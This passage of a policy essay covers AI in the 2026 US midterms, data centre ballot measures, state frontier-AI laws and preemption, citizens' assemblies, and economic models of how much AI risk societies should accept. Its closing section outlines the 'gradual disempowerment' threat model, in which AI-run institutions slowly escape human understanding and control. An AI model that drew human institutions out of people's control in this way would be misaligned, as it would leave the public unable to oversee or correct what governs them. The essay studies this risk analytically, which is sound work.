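The networks' overall win rates are a poor guide to their influence. White shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent its general-election money mostly on safe seats. Backing a certain winner can't change the result, though it may make the winner more willing to talk to the network.

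Voters were much clearer about data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they backed restrictions or rejected development in 40 of the 41 local measures on that day's ballots. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the questions in Illinois were advisory, so officials there can ignore the results.

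### Did AI decide any of the races?

Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. This is plausible in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres a central part of his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Democrats running for offices at every level in Texas also campaigned on the subject. Texas's new senator wants to end a state tax break for data centres that will cost a projected $3.3 billion.

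But Democrats did well almost everywhere. They gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Rich donors with other interests also lost, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026). *Big money flops as Democrats sweep US Congress* (AFP, 2026) treats the result mainly as a rout of Trump and his party. Someone who voted for Brown might have been voting against Trump without thinking about data centres.

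A better test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with similar Republicans who weren't. Suppose the first group did nine percentage points worse than in the previous election and the second did eight points worse. The nine-point drop alone would make AI money look very harmful, but at most about one point could be due to it. Even that estimate might be wrong, because super PACs choose whom to help. If they picked candidates who were already in trouble, their money would look harmful even if it had no effect or helped.

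The available results don't include such a comparison, so they can't show that anyone lost a seat because of AI. But they do show that spending tens of millions of dollars didn't protect the industry's allies from a national swing. Sam Altman had already said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The ballot measures are stronger evidence because each covered a single subject and there was no candidate whose party could influence the vote. They aren't a random sample, since people put such questions on the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, it is hard to explain why data centres lost on 40 of the 41 measures unless many people cared enough to vote against them.

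Voters' concerns were mostly local. They worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Someone can object to a data centre next door but be happy for a company to train the same model in another state. Strong concern about data centres therefore doesn't imply strong concern about catastrophic risk, and a politician could satisfy many of these voters with cheaper electricity and stricter zoning while leaving frontier companies alone.

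### What happened to the state laws

The two best-known American laws on frontier AI came before the midterms, and both are weaker than the bills their supporters first proposed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, legislators wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

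New York's RAISE Act was weakened considerably after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording from SB 53.

| | What legislators first passed | What became law |
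|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047: audits, shutdown ability and a ban on releasing dangerous models | SB 53: published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million |
| New York | A ban on releasing dangerous models, fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

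New York kept one stricter rule, which requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. SB 53 generally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Neither law lets the state stop a company from releasing a model. The fines are also tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, which for Anthropic is $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

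Low salience helps explain these changes. Legislators could tell voters they had passed an AI safety law, and hardly anyone outside the field would notice that the ban on releasing dangerous models had gone, while the companies followed the wording closely. Newsom and Hochul may also have believed that stricter laws would drive developers away or target the wrong models. But a governor who expected to lose votes for removing the ban would have had more reason to keep it.

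### The fight over preemption

The industry next sought to stop states from making such laws at all through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies say 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China. Their argument has some merit, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But strict national rules could solve that problem as well as weak ones could.

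Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. An alliance of state officials, child-safety campaigners and senators from both parties defeated a provision that a large industry and the president both wanted. These groups were organised too, and many cared more about protecting children or the powers of their states than about frontier AI.

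Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order matters more as a deterrent, because a state that passes a strict law now risks being sued and losing funding.

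The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) proposes that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate developers, a federal law like this would probably override them. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so it would remove the main state safeguards against catastrophic risk without putting a comparable regulator in their place.

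The White House framework would let states keep general laws against fraud, laws that protect children and consumers, and their power to decide where data centres go. These exceptions follow public opinion fairly closely, because they preserve powers that voters notice, while few voters know about the powers the White House tried to remove.

The main federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier AI with federal safety rules. A separate draft would suspend state AI laws for three years. Neither had become law by early December. Congress must start again in January with any bill it hasn't passed, and a new version of the FRONTIER Act could lose its strongest clauses, as the state bills did.

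### What the new Congress can do

Voters who want stricter AI laws will find it easier to protect existing laws than to get new ones. Democrats can stop preemption by refusing to pass it in one house of Congress, but to pass a strict safety law they need either the signature of Trump, who opposes "robust regulation", or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In the House, that is 290 votes if everyone votes, 32 more than the Democrats' projected 258 seats.

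Democrats may not want a strict AI law. Many of them won without telling voters what they would do about frontier models, so they can't be sure what their supporters expect, and their supporters can't easily accuse them of breaking a promise. Think Big also helped some of them win. Republicans face similar uncertainty because more than half of their voters think AI is moving too fast, while their president wants to speed it up.

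Voters currently have more say over where companies build data centres than over the AI they train there. The link between opinion and decisions was strongest in the Ohio towns that banned data centres, because people voted on the issue directly and no representative could bargain away the result. It was weakest on frontier safety, where a large majority wants more control but candidates rarely had to say which rules they would support. A serious accident could quickly change that by making AI an issue people vote on.

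## Should citizens decide directly how AI is developed?

The ballot measures of November 2026 let some Americans vote on data centres, but not on whether companies should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to make that choice alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

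1. AGI would profoundly change the lives of everyone in a society.
2. In a democracy, a decision with such effects is legitimate only if the people make it, directly or through their representatives.
3. A few people at a few companies are deciding to build AGI without the people's authority.
4. Building AGI in this way is therefore illegitimate.

Lazar and Pascal want the public to approve AGI before anyone builds it, and they don't think a company's board can give that approval on everyone's behalf. Their argument is about who decides, so it would apply even if AGI were perfectly safe. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes the same complaint about Sam Altman, who had said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, though nobody elected him to make that trade.

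In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement against building superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

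*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, one of those calling for the prohibition, as saying that the proposal simply requires adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition for lifting the ban but not the second, "strong public buy-in", which would let the public keep the ban even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The proposal doesn't define that phrase, which could mean 51% of Americans in a poll or two-thirds of the world's voters in a referendum.

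### Does building AGI require consent?

Democracies usually let people develop whatever the law doesn't forbid. Companies sold cars, contraceptive pills and internet connections without a public vote, though all three changed how most people live. Elected legislators could forbid AGI and haven't, so an AI company could argue that the people's representatives have allowed it.

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology if they choose. The example shows that legislators can ban a technology, but not that inventors need permission in advance. A general rule requiring such permission would have given the public a veto over the printing press.

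The second premise is more convincing if it covers fewer decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The consent argument is therefore much stronger for a training run that might end in a catastrophe nobody could opt out of than for an ordinary new product such as a chatbot, which people who dislike it can mostly avoid. Legislators' silence is also weak evidence of consent, because so few of them have had to tell voters what they think about frontier AI.

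Even a unanimous American vote wouldn't mean that everyone affected had consented, since about 96% of people live in other countries. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons) accepts that the people affected by an activity should control it, but concedes that states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote and that it is hard to say exactly who is affected. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) suggests a worldwide assembly. This would give foreigners a voice, but governments would not have to follow its recommendations.

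The argument that AGI requires public consent supports the public's right to decide about AGI, but not the conclusion that the public should reject it. A ban would also affect future people, who can't consent to anything. If AGI could cure a disease ten years sooner, stopping it would harm patients who never agreed to wait. Supporters of a ban can reply that imposing a danger on people is worse than withholding a benefit, which may be right but is a separate moral claim from the one about consent.

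### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often say they are democratising AI when they mean that more people can use it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase.

| What becomes more democratic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A free chatbot |
| Development | More people can build or adapt it | BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers helped build |
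| Profits | More people share the income | A company's promise to donate part of any enormous profits |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | A citizens' assembly |

Democratic governance of AI can conflict with letting more people use and develop it. An AI tool for discovering drugs can also find new poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from having it. If the public voted for these reasons to restrict the tool to licensed laboratories, governance would become more democratic, but fewer people could use the tool or help develop it.

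People can also be given access to AI, or a share of its profits, without having a say in how it is developed. Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", let anyone download its image generator, but the company made that decision. A company could also promise to give away much of its profit once it earned more than 1% of the world's economic output, which is over $1 trillion a year, and still decide by itself what to build.

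Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. This seems right for the drug tool but less convincing for profits, since a majority could vote to keep all the gains and the minority would still have a fair claim to a share.

### Experiments with public input

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, proposed using assemblies to hold AI companies accountable. They think the board gave way partly because it lacked legitimacy and had barely explained itself. But most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave,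 and they could have made the same threat to an assembly.

Since 2023, companies, universities and local governments have tried several ways of asking the public about AI.

| Organiser | Participants | Question | Result | Duty to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative | What rules should a chatbot follow? | A "public constitution" and a model trained on it | None |
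| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | How could the public give input on AI? | Trial methods | None |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people from several countries each time | How should AI chatbots treat their users? | Opinions for Meta to consider | None |
| EPFL, a Swiss university, 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | How should society handle AI? | 20 proposals | None |
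| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 40 residents | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations | Advisory |

Anthropic's experiment came closest to changing an advanced model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says the company ran it because a small number of developers were setting AI models' values with little public input. Participants voted online on one another's rules or added their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Four researchers, including Anthropic staff, then turned the public's statements into principles for training (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

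The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) reports that the resulting model showed less bias than a comparison model on all nine dimensions tested, such as race and disability, and was about as capable. The Project also said that the version of Claude released in March 2024 was "based on the constitution we created", but Ovadya and colleagues describe a much smaller effect, with one clause used in training a public model. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and Claude but without consulting the public. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, thinks the grant programme never came close to what a company with so many users could do.

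The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to get a representative group. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the four days. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have degrees and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers chose the final 40 by a weighted draw, which partly corrected for these differences.

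The Swiss participants proposed a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and support for people changing careers. They also asked for long-term research funding, which could benefit EPFL, the university that hosted them. An outside association designed the discussions, and there is no sign that EPFL steered the result. But an assembly with real power would need a host that doesn't stand to gain from its proposals.

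Snohomish County asked a narrower question about its own use of AI. Residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can act on such advice directly because it decides which software its staff use.

National governments have been more hesitant. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI, RTÉ reported. It had to repeat the request six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, researchers have recommended a permanent assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

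Nobody asked any of the groups in the table to decide whether companies should build AGI, or how quickly. Lazar and Pascal had warned that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the input also chooses the question.

### How much power did the public get?

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale measures how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed over to the public.

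| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone |
| L1 | The public advises when the authority asks, on a question the authority chooses |
| L2 | The public's decision takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | The public's decision is binding |
| L4 | Binding public decisions start automatically, for example before each major release |
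| L5 | Democratic institutions also decide when and how to hold such processes |

They rate Anthropic's public constitution at about L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for editing and rejecting what the public wrote, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

The Swiss assembly rates slightly lower. It is L0 with respect to the government, because a university started the process and the Swiss government gave up no power, even though the proposals may inform politicians, as at L1. The assembly may still have produced the better discussion, since its members spent four days together while Anthropic's participants voted on short statements online.

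A high level on the scale doesn't guarantee democracy. Ovadya and colleagues place the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at L4, but the board's members aren't meant to represent the public. The scale also doesn't measure how much a decision matters. A company could give the public a binding vote on its chatbot's tone of voice and keep every decision about dangerous models for itself.

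### Could majorities impose their values?

Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, from homogenising democracy, in which the majority imposes its values on everyone. In a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, the Muslims may never get a mosque if residents vote on every new building.

A direct vote could ban AI even though many people want to use it. If a quarter of the public likes a product, half dislikes it and the rest don't care, a vote would ban it by two to one, although the people who dislike it could just not use it. Masley sees the same impulse to ban what one dislikes in campaigns against data centres. Campaigners often say that nobody wants data centres, even though millions of people use AI every day. Neighbours have to live with the noise and the demand for power,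 but Masley thinks these burdens are no worse than those of other industries. If Masley is right, the local bans deserve less praise as democratic decisions than their large majorities suggest.

Masley also objects to voting on what AI models should believe. More Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, and a model that followed majority opinion might express the same view. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar concern about Anthropic's experiment, in which the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone.

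The best reply is to limit what the public votes on. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most choices about AI, and would use democratic processes mainly for effects on society as a whole. Masley accepts democratic control over serious dangers, just as the public may decide whether people's neighbours can own nuclear weapons. The objection therefore does not apply to the cases where the consent argument is strongest.

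Who should choose a popular chatbot's values is a harder question. If the public doesn't choose them, a few employees will. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. Masley would like communities with different values to have their own models. A country could afford one, since the Swiss model Apertus probably cost around $11 million to train, but anyone who needs a frontier model would still have to accept its developer's values.

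### Do citizens know enough, and can they act in time?

Most people know little about how AI works, but some decisions about it don't depend on technical knowledge. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and would bring medical advances two years sooner. Estimating the 2% requires experts, but they can't determine from their training whether the risk is worth taking.

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that citizens’ assemblies decide how much risk a society should accept and later judge whether institutions acted properly. Specialists would investigate technical failures.

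This works less well when experts disagree. If one witness puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, whoever picks the witnesses may determine the result. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore wants assemblies to hear competing experts.

Assemblies are also slow. The Swiss one met in November 2025 and published its report in February 2026, which would be too slow for an emergency such as AI agents attacking a hospital. Xiyue suggests that assemblies set the limits of emergency powers in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. An assembly could also set a maximum acceptable risk once a year and leave regulators to apply it to each new model.

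Landemore has a faster plan for consulting the whole world. AI companies would use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would correct the draft. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users aren't representative and that models could distort their answers. The companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be collecting and summarising people's views on how to control AI companies.

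*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a different role for a global assembly, as a trusted witness independent of rival companies and governments. Landemore and Tang think these rivals would slow down if each could be sure that the others would too. This matches the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's race model, where firms might either race or pace. But the assembly's members would depend on technical evaluators to tell them what was happening inside each company, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to believe the assembly.

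### Who controls the assembly?

People chosen by lot don't face elections, so voters can't reward or punish them, as Fearon's definition of accountability requires. In the earlier formula, an official stays loyal when *pV > b*, where *V* is the value of keeping office and *b* is the value of any favour a company might offer. For assembly members *V* is zero, so the threat of removal has no effect. They are protected from company influence mainly because *b* is usually small, since they need no campaign money and lobbyists can't court them before the draw.

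A citizens' assembly would be less protected from company influence if it could block a model worth billions of dollars, because companies would have far more reason to try to sway its members. Short terms for members would help. The assembly could also make proposals and leave the final decision to voters, as Ireland's did before the 2018 referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

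### When consultation is only publicity

A company can survey the public without giving up any power. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Their most common hope was that AI would cure diseases, and their most common fear was that it would take jobs. The results are useful, but Anthropic didn't have to act on them.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, tell companies that democratic processes would cost them much less than complying with later regulation or losing the public's trust. This argument may persuade executives to try them, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because a company might hold an assembly to convince legislators that no law is needed.

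Weak consultation can still do some good. Anthropic's experiment produced a less biased model, and Meta learned how to run discussions across many countries. The Democracy Levels make it easier to see when a company presents advice as control. A good test is whether the company says in advance which decision the public will make and on what grounds it could refuse to follow that decision.

A company that gave an assembly a binding vote on its next release would pass that test, but it would risk falling behind competitors that didn't. A law could remove that risk among developers in the same country by giving an assembly the same power over all of them. But legislators would have to hand over some of their own power to people they didn't choose, and Ireland's slow response to a request for a purely advisory assembly suggests that few governments are eager to do so.

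## Would democratic control slow AI down, and could it last?

Voters with the power to set the pace of AI might not choose to slow it down. Polls show that most Americans think it is moving too fast, but they don't measure how much income or medical progress people would give up for safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) tried to work out how much risk a well-informed society should accept.

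### How much risk is worth taking?

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*δv ≤ g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth that AI brings and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The risk therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain.

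As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before if *γ* is 1, a quarter if 2, and an eighth if 3.

| *γ* | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
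|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption, and society should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

A second model adds medical progress. Society decides once whether to use AI and faces the extinction risk all at the same time. If AI works, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

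| *γ* | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify much more risk because a person loses as much by dying of cancer as by dying in an AI catastrophe. Higher consumption can't justify as much risk, since its benefits have an upper limit when *γ* is above 1. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance of extinction risk when *γ* is above 1, however fast the economy grows.

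Informed voters would therefore disagree about AI partly because they disagree about how much it would improve medicine. Suppose *γ* is 2 and voters believe Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. They should reject AI if they expect only higher incomes, but accept it if they expect to live twice as long.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many voters would find extinction worse because it also prevents future generations from living, so they would accept less risk than the tables suggest.

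Voters could also pay to make AI safer first. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones calculates that such a risk, spread over 20 years, could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

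*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a delay could reduce the risk of catastrophe. A lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the same path it would have followed without the delay. Because computing power doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

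Over five years, customers would lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received, and they would get nothing for the first two years. A politician who supported the plan would face angry customers well before anyone could tell whether it had worked. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive than Gan assumes, a year's delay won't reduce the danger this much.

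### Would older voters want to hurry?

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore increase average life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

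*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make the surgery safer, but some patients will die first. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people who want to live as long as possible should launch once the risk falls to

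*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate now, *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch when it reaches 48%, after about four months. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until it reaches 13%.

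Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to think AI is developing too fast, even though people who are old, ill or poor should want faster development because they have less to lose. In May 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). But younger people worry more about AI's effects over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026).

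These polls suggest that age alone is a poor guide to how people would vote. Bostrom also points out that an old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. The polls don't refute his reasoning about self-interest, though, because probably few respondents were imagining a 1,400-year life.

A bigger weakness is that Bostrom's calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. Many of those people also want humanity to continue after they die, and would reject a gamble that offered them longer lives but carried a high risk of human extinction. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written widely about AI risk, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in current circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

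Bostrom suggests a more moderate approach in practice than the 97% figure implies. Companies would develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Safety research should progress fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the dangerous system itself. Old voters would also lose less from such a pause than from a long delay now.

### What would politicians slow down?

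Elections give politicians a reason to prevent harms that voters can see and connect to a decision. If an AI model hacks a hospital, voters may blame the official who allowed its release. Around 170,000 people die every day, but few of their relatives would blame a politician for a cure that arrived two years late. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a catastrophe, because voters never see it.

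Accountable governments would therefore tend to restrict chatbots that harm children before they restrict research inside AI companies. They might also speed up some uses of AI. A president who has promised new cancer drugs before the next election has a reason to remove obstacles to medical AI, whatever else the same models can do. Democratic control would probably slow the release of harmful products more than the development of stronger models.

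Voters could also slow AI down too early. If a government pauses development and nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and oppose another one when it would be more useful.

A strict limit might only move AI development elsewhere. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would shift development from civilian companies to the military, where the public sees less. Officials would then have less to fear from voters. Companies might also move research to countries with weaker rules, and the first country would lose some of its influence over safety.

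These are reasons to design limits carefully and to cover military projects and foreign rivals where possible. Agreement with rivals may also become easier. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks if AI improves gradually, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. That could make American voters and Chinese officials more willing to stop before superintelligence.

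### Risks to people abroad

Even a perfectly informed electorate might take too much risk, because foreigners can't vote. Suppose a new American model adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, a quarter of it in the United States.

| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $500 billion | $250 billion | +$250 billion |
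| Rest of the world | $200 billion | $750 billion | −$550 billion |
| Everyone | $700 billion | $1,000 billion | −$300 billion |

American voters who considered only themselves would approve the model, even though it does more harm than good. Such voters in any country approve a model when *B > pL*, where *B* is their own country's benefit, *p* is the added risk of a catastrophe and *L* is their own country's loss if one happens. The formula omits losses abroad, so a country can create the same hazard externality as a company.

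A selfish electorate still has a reason to avoid very large risks, since a catastrophe would kill its own members too. In a model of two rival states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that above a certain level of risk, pausing is a state's best choice even if it cares only about itself. Below that level, foreigners have to rely on their own governments' bargaining power. The EU can threaten to close its market to a dangerous model, but a poor country with few AI customers has little leverage.

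### Would dictators be more careful?

A dictator can order a long pause that voters would never tolerate. By Jones's reasoning, a very rich ruler should also be cautious about risking extinction, since extra consumption adds almost nothing to the welfare of someone who can already buy anything.

But dictators have other reasons to take the risk. AI could give an elderly ruler decades more life and make any ruler more secure, as facial recognition already does for Chinese local authorities. A dictator can also survive an accident that would bring down an elected government, especially if the press can't report it. Officials who fear punishment may hide the accident from the ruler. Democracies are better at learning from visible failures, but neither system gives leaders a strong reason to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

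### When governments no longer need taxpayers

Citizens have power over governments through elections, and also because governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI filled most of these roles, citizens could keep the right to vote and still lose much of their influence.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how this could begin in the economy:

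1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior employees.
2. Governments earn less from taxing work and more from the companies that own AI.
3. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer brings in much revenue, so leaders have less reason to pay for it.
4. Citizens who object have little to bargain with, because the economy runs without them.

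If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing work, a strike by a quarter of all workers cuts its revenue by 20% while the strike lasts. If taxes on work provide only 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by 2.5%.

Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil can neglect their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, but wrongly claims that most people in all three live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their rulers share some of the oil money but face no national election that could remove them, so these countries show that people can be comfortable without having much power.

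Democracy doesn't automatically end when citizens lose economic leverage. Norway is the best example. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and its voters still control how the government uses the money. *How governments might respond to the economic upheaval* expresses a preference for AGI to be developed in Norway rather than Saudi Arabia for this kind of reason. Politicians also court pensioners, even though most no longer work. Still, losing economic leverage removes one of democracy's defences, which makes the others more important.

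*Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to share the proceeds. That would help people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies and less dependent on citizens. Giving each citizen shares in AI companies and taxing the income might work better because the state would still collect its money from the public. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies, which could help people agree on what to demand but would not by themselves give people a way to enforce those demands.

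### Losing influence without a takeover

In Drago and Laine's account, powerful people stop needing everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a broader danger in which even those who seem to be in charge could lose control without anyone intending it.

Suppose one ministry lets AI draft its policies because the drafts are better and arrive in minutes. Other ministries follow to keep up. Officials approve more drafts than they can read, and after some years none of them could write one without AI. Companies and news organisations go through the same process. Each step seems reasonable, but together the steps leave people unable to understand or change what their institutions do. As governments rely less on human work and support, they also have less reason to respond to human needs.

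The best objection is that people could use well-aligned AI to protect their influence and to monitor officials. A gradual process also gives voters time to notice and object. But this is an example of Olson's problem of concentrated and diffuse interests, because a ministry that returned to slower human work would suffer immediately, while the loss of influence would be spread across the public and hard to measure.

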